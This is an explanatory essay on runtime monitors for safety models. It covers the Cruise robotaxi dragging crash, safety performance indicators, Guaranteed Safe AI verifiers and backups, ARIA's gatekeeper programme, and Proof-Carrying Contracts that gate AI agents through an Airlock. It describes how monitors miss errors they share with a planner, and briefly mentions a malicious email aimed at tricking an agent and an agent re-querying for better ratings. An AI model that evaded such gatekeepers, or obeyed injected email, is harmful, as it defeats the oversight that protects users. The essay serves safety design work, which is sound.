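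Where harm builds up over many steps, the agent can respond in stages. Ville's inequality applies to any threshold, so if the model is correct, the monitor's wealth has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 5. In the wind, it reaches 5 in about 36 steps. The robot could then slow down or move away from the ledge, since doing so on a false alarm would do little harm, and stop when the wealth reaches 20. It could also practise in a safe place first, although that tests the model only if the wind there is the same as at the ledge.

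Some faults are too small to detect in time. Giacobbe and colleagues weakened the commands of a simulated LQR controller by 5%, which violated the monitored condition at every step. Their three monitors each detected the fault in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs. When they weakened the commands by 20%, every monitor detected every fault, with median delays of 1,349 to 2,264 observations.

### Mismatches that do not affect safety

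A model can be wrong in ways that leave its safety guarantee intact. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a model to check whether it grants loans to two groups at similar rates. If the model is wrong about how many people from each group apply, but right about how often each group gets a loan, the fairness check is still correct. An ordinary monitor reports a mismatch anyway. Henzinger and colleagues therefore let engineers weight each prediction, and a monitor that counted only the loan decisions reported no mismatch.

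Weights can also make a monitor more sensitive to danger. In another of their examples, the model treats a group of safe states as impossible to leave. An unexpected move within the group is harmless, but an unexpected exit can lead to an unsafe state. Giving exits more weight made the monitor detect the dangerous error earlier. But weighting requires the engineer to know which transitions the safety argument depends on, and the estimates become precise more slowly because less of the data counts.

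Giacobbe and colleagues monitor a condition taken from the proof itself. Their proofs use a supermartingale certificate, a quantity that must fall on average by at least a set amount at each step. For a robot climbing a hill, the quantity could be its distance from the target. Each step takes the robot 0.01 units forward, or 0.01 back if it slips. If it slips 25% of the time, the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average, which proves that the robot will reach the target. The monitor bets only against this average fall and ignores the model's other predictions.

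This still doesn't remove every irrelevant alarm. If a steep section raises the chance of slipping to 30%, the average fall there is only 0.004. The certificate's condition is then false, but the robot will still arrive. As with the bouncing ball, a weaker condition would have supported the same conclusion.

Another option is to monitor the harm instead of the model. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) recommends alarms that ignore changes in the data unless they make a system's errors significantly worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the average loss to date is too far above its normal level. This approach suits systems that make many small mistakes, such as email sorters. For a robot near a ledge, the loss is the fall itself, so the monitor has to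 detect earlier signs, such as slips.

After an alarm, an engineer can look at which bets gained most to help decide whether the model's error matters. In the windy example, these would be bets that the agent ends up further to the right than the model allows. That drift is dangerous if the ledge is on the right, but may be harmless if a wall is there instead.

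## The Cruise robotaxi crash and a fallback chosen on a false belief

An alarm helps only if the response to it is safe. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and stopped. She was still underneath when the car tried to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk, and it dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

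### From the first impact to the final stop

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the crash from the car's data and published the analysis with parts blacked out (Cruise, 2024). Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used that analysis to build a timeline and drew his own conclusions in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

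| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against the signal. The robotaxi speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crosses its lane |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 m ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her with its left front wheel |
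| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit the pedestrian even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, since the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that. Koopman adds that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

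The dragging is less open to dispute. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### What the software got wrong

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where the car had been hit. After a frontal impact with a pedestrian, it should have made an emergency stop and remained stopped. But just before contact, the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers. They detected only her raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact, and chose a milder response called an "outermost lane stop".

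The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The software therefore rejected the place where the car had stopped and looked for another one further on. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the mistake about the side impact.

The software also failed to recognise that someone was under the car. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them, and it began the pullover as if nobody were in the way.

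After a collision, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so its failure to identify her as one did not cause the pullover. Cruise's engineers had therefore allowed for uncertainty about what the car had hit, but not about where that person or object was.

Exponent found no broken sensor or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. A monitor that checked only for malfunctions would have detected nothing until the pedestrian's body made the wheels turn at different speeds. The software then treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car. That diagnosis was also wrong, but stopping was the right response to either a faulty wheel or a trapped person. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

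### Safe, recoverable and trigger states

The guarantee that pulling over would reduce risk was itself conditional on nobody being under the car or in its path. Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the industry's definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal.

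A fallback must be able to recover from the state in which the monitor triggers it. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, expresses this with three sets of states:

T ⊆ R ⊆ S

The sign ⊆ means "is contained in". As in the Simplex architecture, S is the set of safe (or admissible) states and R is the set of recoverable ones. T is the trigger set. The monitor leaves the main controller in charge while the system is inside T, and the fallback takes over when the system leaves T. Al-Eryani describes confusing R with S as a common error.

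Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s (18 mph) towards a person lying in the road. Its brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow it by 8 m/s². To stop, it needs

0.3 × 8 + 8²/(2 × 8) = 2.4 + 4 = 6.4 m

If the software also takes half a second to detect the person, the car covers another 4 m first. The boundaries are then:

| Distance to the person | State |
|---|---|
| More than 10.4 m | Inside the trigger set, so the car may continue |
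| 6.4 to 10.4 m | Recoverable, but the fallback must already have been triggered |
| Less than 6.4 m | Safe for the moment, but no longer recoverable |
| 0 m | Collision |

These figures are close to those of the crash. The pedestrian landed about 6.5 m ahead of the car, and Exponent calculated that this was the last point at which braking could have avoided contact. At that speed, any delay in detecting her made the collision unavoidable, and the car sent its braking command about half a second later. The car in the example could allow for a half-second delay at 5.6 m/s (12.5 mph) or less.

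A designer can make more situations recoverable by having the car slow down before anyone is in its path. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) accepts that it may be impractical to predict where a pedestrian will land after another car hits her. But the software had enough information to predict a likely collision in the next lane, and it could have slowed the car without predicting where she would land. According to Koopman, a model of the world will always leave something out, so hazard analysis should provide a response for situations the model cannot represent.

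### Choosing a response when the state is uncertain

Once the pedestrian was under the car, staying still would at least have avoided dragging her. The car had reason to wait even without knowing she was there, because it had just hit something that might have been a person and had lost track of a pedestrian moments earlier.

As in the PocketOS case, the choice depends on whether the expected harm of acting at once is greater than the harm of waiting. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, a car that would have to wait a minute should pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.01%. A car that has just lost track of a pedestrian is unlikely to have good evidence that the chance is that low. Waiting would also have done little harm here. Koopman reports that remote workers connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but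 the pullover had already begun.

Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until the position of every pedestrian, including anyone who might be underneath it, is unambiguous. He also recommends a brief wait for remote help. Cruise had a reason to prefer pulling over quickly, because residents and officials had complained that its cars blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suggests this pressure may have influenced the design, although the published reports do not confirm it.

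### The recall of 950 vehicles

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered the collision detection software in 950 driverless vehicles. The defect could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. Cruise updated the software and stated that the update would have kept the car stationary in the 2 October crash. The filing does not explain how the new software recognises such a collision, or how it performs in other kinds of collision.

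Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its leaders had called the crash an "extremely rare event". Koopman replies that road deaths are commonly counted per 100 million miles, so an event can be rare and still pose an unacceptable risk.

Engineers cannot easily check such a rate by driving. To show with 95% confidence that the event happens less than once in 100 million miles, they would need about 300 million miles without one. They also had too few real collisions with pedestrians to learn much about what happens afterwards. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had found only five involving Cruise's cars when it closed its investigation, after Cruise had ceased operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

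### Counting violations of safety claims

Engineers can find errors in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe, sooner if they monitor its claims instead of waiting for injuries. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that Koopman originated, requires developers to do this with safety performance indicators. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that each indicator is linked to a claim in the safety case and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

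One claim in Cruise's case might have been that the software misjudges the side of an impact in fewer than 1% of collisions. Engineers could test this by comparing the software's record with video of every contact, including minor bumps. If the software were wrong 10% of the time, a review of 30 contacts would have a 96% chance of finding at least one error. A single error would give engineers a reason to investigate before anyone got hurt, though it would not prove that the rate is above 1%. They could also count how often the software loses track of a nearby pedestrian or how often the map mislabels a lane.

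These are leading indicators, which warn of possible losses. Lagging indicators, such as injuries, record losses that have already happened. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. After a violation, the developer should find the cause and respond in proportion to the risk, for example by lowering speeds, closing some areas to the cars or grounding the fleet.

An indicator that stays within its threshold does not prove the claim. Minor bumps with bins and traffic cones, for example, might never reproduce the sensor problem caused by a person lying close to the front of the car. Ratiu and colleagues also warn that developers may not have time to analyse a violation and respond before a loss occurs. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If an injury happens before any lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold, the set of indicators has a gap.

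### When waiting causes harm

Stopping to wait for a person can also cause problems, so the Cruise crash does not show that a car in doubt should always do so. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic signals. Robotaxis run by Waymo, a competitor of Cruise, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion.

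Asking a person is a safe fallback only if someone can answer in time. Suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If a blackout raises requests to 60 a minute, 600 will be waiting after half an hour, and a new request will take 15 minutes to reach a worker. The service could work well on an ordinary day and still fail in a blackout, because the blackout makes many cars ask for help at once.

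Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, and warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or fire. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should respond to the blackout by requiring proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

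Waymo decided to give its cars more information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes sense at a junction where the car can see the other traffic, but it would not help a car that may have someone underneath it. Developers need to choose the fallback for each situation and decide what the car should do if it gets no answer.

### Rules and recalls in 2026

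Regulators now ask for more evidence after cars enter service. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation requires manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and to keep monitoring them on the road. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a draft amendment from May that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new wording is closer to Koopman's view that such a fallback only reduces risk.

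California also changed its rules in 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a safety case as a document that manufacturers must refine throughout a system's life. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* explains that manufacturers must now report system failures and immobilised vehicles. The reports of immobilised vehicles should help regulators see how often stopping causes problems.

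Recent recalls show that robotaxis still move when they should stay stopped. In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped when police signalled them to (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Regulators are also checking whether an earlier software fix, which Waymo issued in 2025, kept its cars from passing school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. This is a good reason to investigate, but to judge how much the fix helped, regulators also need to know how often the cars encountered stopped school buses before and after it.

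## Guaranteed Safe AI and the world model it depends on

Cruise's software based its response on a mistaken picture of where the pedestrian was. Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals that would make an AI system's picture of the world a separate part of the system, so that people can inspect it and a program can prove claims about it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the family and argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to supply a numerical safety guarantee.

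Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI doubt that testing alone can guarantee safety. If a self-driving car travels a million miles without its test driver stepping in, that is good evidence of its future safety only if conditions stay the same. But human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

### Three components

A Guaranteed Safe AI system has a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that works out how well the system meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues write the world model as a function:

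m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

S is the set of states the world can be in, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets of them. The model gives, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the agent observes.

The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the highest chance of a collision. The verifier calculates or bounds ψ(π, m), and the system passes if the result is within a permitted range.

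The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate these effects where feasible. The verifier cannot check whether the model meets this requirement, because it only compares the policy with the model.

### A car passing a parked van

Suppose a car is about to pass a parked van, and a pedestrian may step out from behind the van, at least 12 m ahead of the car. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, then slow the car at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. The road is wet 10% of the time, and the car cannot detect when it is. The specification allows at most a 1% chance of a collision.

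| Speed | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, wet | Highest chance of a collision in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 6.4 m | 10.4 m | 0% |
| 10 m/s | 9.25 m | 15.5 m | 10% |

The verifier approves 8 m/s and rejects 10 m/s. Its certificate shows that a car with these brakes travelling at 8 m/s stops in time whenever a pedestrian steps out at least 12 m ahead. The world model supplies the 12 m, the strength of the brakes and the assumption that the road is either dry or wet. On ice that allows only 2 m/s² of braking, the car would need 18.4 m to stop. The proof would still be valid, but the car could hit the pedestrian.

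The model in this example gives a probability for a wet road but none for the pedestrian stepping out, which may happen at any moment. Uncertainty without a probability is called Knightian uncertainty, and here the verifier has to handle it by assuming the worst case. If the designer had assumed that someone steps out on 5% of trips, whatever the weather, the chance of a collision at 10 m/s would be 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, and the verifier would have approved that speed. But 5% might be far too low near a school.

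Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people as a set of possible behaviours, with a proof that holds for every one of them. Nobody then has to predict what a person will do, and the model stays simple enough to read. But the car drives more slowly than it usually needs to. The set must also have limits, because if it included a pedestrian appearing 1 m ahead, the car would have to pass every van at a brisk walking pace.

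### Where the world model could come from

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if developers succeeded in building them:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: the training data contain hidden assumptions about the world |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it takes known scientific models seriously enough |
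| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | None: the safety claim must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 removes the premise that the world model is correct, but few useful claims are true in every possible world. Whether a drug harms a patient, for example, depends on facts about the patient's body. A system can combine levels, with a stronger model of its own sensors than of the people around it.

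Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as programs that people can read. A system could also learn a probability for each of many theories, as the Bayesian guardrail does. The most ambitious option is to derive the model from physics. They consider current physics accurate enough for this if the proof also shows that the system stays within the conditions where its theories hold. But they concede that predicting whether a molecule is toxic would require data about human cells even if the physics were perfect.

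They also give a simple discount for a model that might be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1%, this is 99% for 10 steps and 37% for 1,000. It is a lower limit because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. Justifying a value for ε is the hard part.

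They also suggest approving the AI for a limited time and shutting it down, or moving it to a safe mode, unless the verifier approves a further period. A certificate for 10 steps is more reliable than one for 1,000, but a hundred 10-step certificates in a row cover the same 1,000 steps, and the combined figure is still 37%. Renewal reduces the risk only if it uses new evidence about the world, such as a fresh measurement of the brakes.

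### Objections to modelling the physical world

Some experts in formal verification think the proposal overstates what can be proved. Engineers can prove that a spacecraft's software follows its design, but not that the spacecraft will land safely, because a safe landing also depends on the hardware and the weather. These critics expect the most serious dangers from AI to be even harder to model because they involve human bodies and minds.

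Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as one application, a system that verifies that the risk of harmful uses of a given DNA sequence is below a set limit. The critics object that this would require predicting how an unfamiliar virus affects a human body, which is far beyond current biology, and that the prediction would have to start from detailed measurements of the body.

Supporters reply that a model can be sound without being exact. A sound model includes everything that could happen, and may include things that could not. For example, "The brakes slow the car by at least 4 m/s²" is sound if the brakes are never weaker than that, even though it doesn't give their exact strength. Similarly, a DNA machine could refuse every sequence that is not on an approved list. Engineers would then only have to prove that the machine obeys the list, which is much easier than simulating a body. But public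 safety would then depend on the judgement of the biologists who approve the sequences, which no proof would cover.

This reply works where people can state a generous limit that still leaves room for useful work, but not where any sound model would have to allow almost anything. For instance, a model of how people might react to a chatbot's advice would either leave out some real reactions or include so many that the verifier would reject nearly every answer. Some supporters accept that the approach is a poor fit for open-ended conversation.

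Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, that would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker needs a model that is accurate for one plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes those assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to write a world model down, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong.

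### Whether a guarantee makes monitoring pointless

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system in operation for signs that its world model is inaccurate, and disabling the AI if any appear. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be unsafe, so they add a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state. In their vehicle example, the backup has a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions.

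In the car and van example, a backup could assume only that the brakes provide at least 2 m/s². At 6 m/s the car would then stop within 10.8 m, even on the ice where the main proof's guarantee fails. A monitor could brake firmly for a moment on the approach, compare the result with the model's prediction, and hand over to the backup if the car slows too little.

The verifier proves only that the car is safe if the world model is right, so it is still useful to monitor for evidence that the model is wrong. One critic approves of monitoring but objects that anyone who really had a guarantee would not need it. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional.

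Suppose the proof has no errors, but the model is wrong on 2% of trips and half of those trips end in harm. The risk of harm is then 1% per trip, and rechecking the proof cannot reduce it. If a monitor detects 90% of the model's failures in time, and the backup prevents harm in 95% of those cases, the risk falls to about 0.15%.

The monitor also needs the proof. Without it, a normal reading from the brakes would show that they work as expected, but not that the car can stop before it reaches a pedestrian. The proof identifies which measurements matter and how large an error the car can tolerate.

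The critic's objection is fairer as a criticism of the name "Guaranteed Safe AI", which suggests that nothing further can go wrong. The formal definition requires a world model, a specification and a verifier, but no monitor or backup. A system could therefore meet the definition yet have no way to respond when its world model fails.

### When the planner and the monitor share a model

A monitor is useful only if it can detect the planner's mistakes. If both use the same world model, an error in that model can cause the planner to make a mistake and the monitor to miss it.

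Suppose a learned model converts camera images into a compact description of the road, and the description leaves out a cyclist. The planner predicts an empty lane. The monitor compares that prediction with the next description, which also shows an empty lane, and finds no discrepancy. If the verifier relies on the same description, it approves the plan. The car may detect the error only when it hits the cyclist. Doyle's control loop had a similar weakness, because its filter and regulator used the same wrong number.

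Say the model is wrong on 1% of trips and the monitor misses 10% of errors. If the misses are independent of the kind of error, 0.1% of trips have an undetected error. Now suppose that the shared description hides half of the errors from the monitor completely:

| Monitoring | Trips with an undetected error |
|---|---|
| No shared blind spot | 0.1% |
| Shared description hides half of the errors | 0.55% |
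| The same, but the monitor catches 99% of the other errors | 0.505% |
| The same as the second row, plus a separate radar that catches 80% of the hidden errors | 0.15% |

A better monitor of the same kind hardly helps, but a radar that doesn't rely on the description removes most of the problem. Shared errors may be more common than these figures suggest, because a planner tends to choose plans that its model overrates, as Suwandi's planner did. A verifier that uses the same model will overrate those plans too.

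Engineers can use a simulator to look for shared blind spots by deleting an object from the description and checking whether the monitor raises an alarm. They can also give the backup a rule that does not use the description, such as braking whenever the radar detects something close ahead.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into developing these ideas, according to the web page for its *Safeguarded AI* programme. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only with a mathematical safety guarantee, and to demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

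The agency has since changed course twice. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million strand to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would arrive without ARIA's help. The agency moved the money to open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

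In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and chose cybersecurity as its main application. It had hoped that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but concluded that rapid progress had proved this hope wrong. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

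Software is much easier to model than a street or a human body, because an attacker on a network can only send bits. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, asks teams to prove security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Each cycle lasts eight weeks: six to build and verify a component, one for an independent red team to attack it, and one to review the results. The red team is included because the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit real attacks, and other assumptions may fail in use. ARIA has since funded eight projects with £22 million.

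The call excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems or compromise suppliers. It estimates that the remaining attacks, which work through code alone, account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave most of the total cost in place.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to model physical systems, so they do not show that the critics were right. But because of them, the programme will do less to test the critics' main claim. Some earlier projects on physical systems are continuing. Building a world model can take a lot of work, and one of these project teams interviewed more than 80 people in the industry to model pharmaceutical supply chains.

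Proofs are getting easier to produce. Verifying seL4, an operating-system core of about 9,300 lines, took roughly 27 person-years, and ARIA expects AI to do such work far faster. A small program can check the finished proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Ammann concludes that trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must be able to audit. She wants AI tools to help them by finding counterexamples and hidden assumptions. But an AI that wrote the assumptions may overlook its own omissions when it reviews them.

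Ammann also recognises a problem that critics had raised about proofs for physical machines. A buyer who receives a valid proof still needs a reason to believe that it describes the machine in front of them.

### Who answers for each premise

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies a similar design to agents that spend money or handle documents for other people. The agent must attach a proof to every operation it requests. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the operation only if the proof is valid.

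Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the agent to send a passport only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. When the agent requests an operation with input i in state s, it must prove that

D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′) for every s′

Here D models the tool by listing every state s′ that the operation might produce, and C is the contract's constraints. The agent must prove this for every state s that meets the contract and fits what the agent can see. When the agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency a commission, the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating, but the hotel scores 5, so the agent still cannot book it.

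The proofs are about the Airlock's records, and Ciliberto and colleagues identify two conditions that connect these to the world. Fidelity means that the records remain a correct description of the world. Adequacy means that whenever the records meet the contract, the world they describe is safe:

ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w)

where ρ(w, s) means that the record s correctly describes the world w.

For the budget, the Airlock records the maximum cost of each payment before sending the instruction, and the payment company must not charge more than that. If these maximums total €1,980 and the company keeps to them, the family spends at most €1,980. If the company charges the full €1,980 plus a hidden €50 fee, the family pays €2,030, even though every proof was valid.

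Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the parties go through the premises before signing and decide how to treat each one. For the travel contract, the result might look like this:

| Premise | Treatment | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The Airlock records each payment before sending it | Proof | The Airlock's developers |
| The payment company never exceeds the maximum charge | Assigned responsibility | The payment company |
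| A hotel's reply matches the booking request | Mitigation: the Airlock compares the two before recording the reply | The Airlock's operator |
| The contract covers everything the family wants to protect | Accepted risk | The family and the agency |

None of these premises is about the agent's honesty or competence, but the agent must be able to act only through the Airlock. For example, the agent never receives the contents of the passport, so a malicious email cannot trick it into sending them elsewhere.

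Some premises still depend on a language model's fallible judgement. The model rates the hotels, and the contract treats its ratings as correct. The Airlock stores each rating so that the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a better one. But a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating than it deserves, and if the agent uses the same model, it may overrate the hotel too.

Assigning responsibility does not make a premise true. Ciliberto and colleagues stress that a company's promise to answer for a failure cannot replace evidence that the company keeps to its limits. They suggest that a contract could automatically trigger a refund if the company's statements show an overcharge. A refund would make up for the loss of €50, but it would not undo the disclosure of a passport.

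The category of accepted risk adds to Gopinath's three statuses for a premise, because the people who would bear the loss may reasonably decide to go ahead even when a premise is unknown. That reasoning does not extend to people outside the agreement, such as a pedestrian who has never heard of the car's world model. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a contract can serve its parties while harming others, and suggest that some contracts should require extra approval or disclosure.
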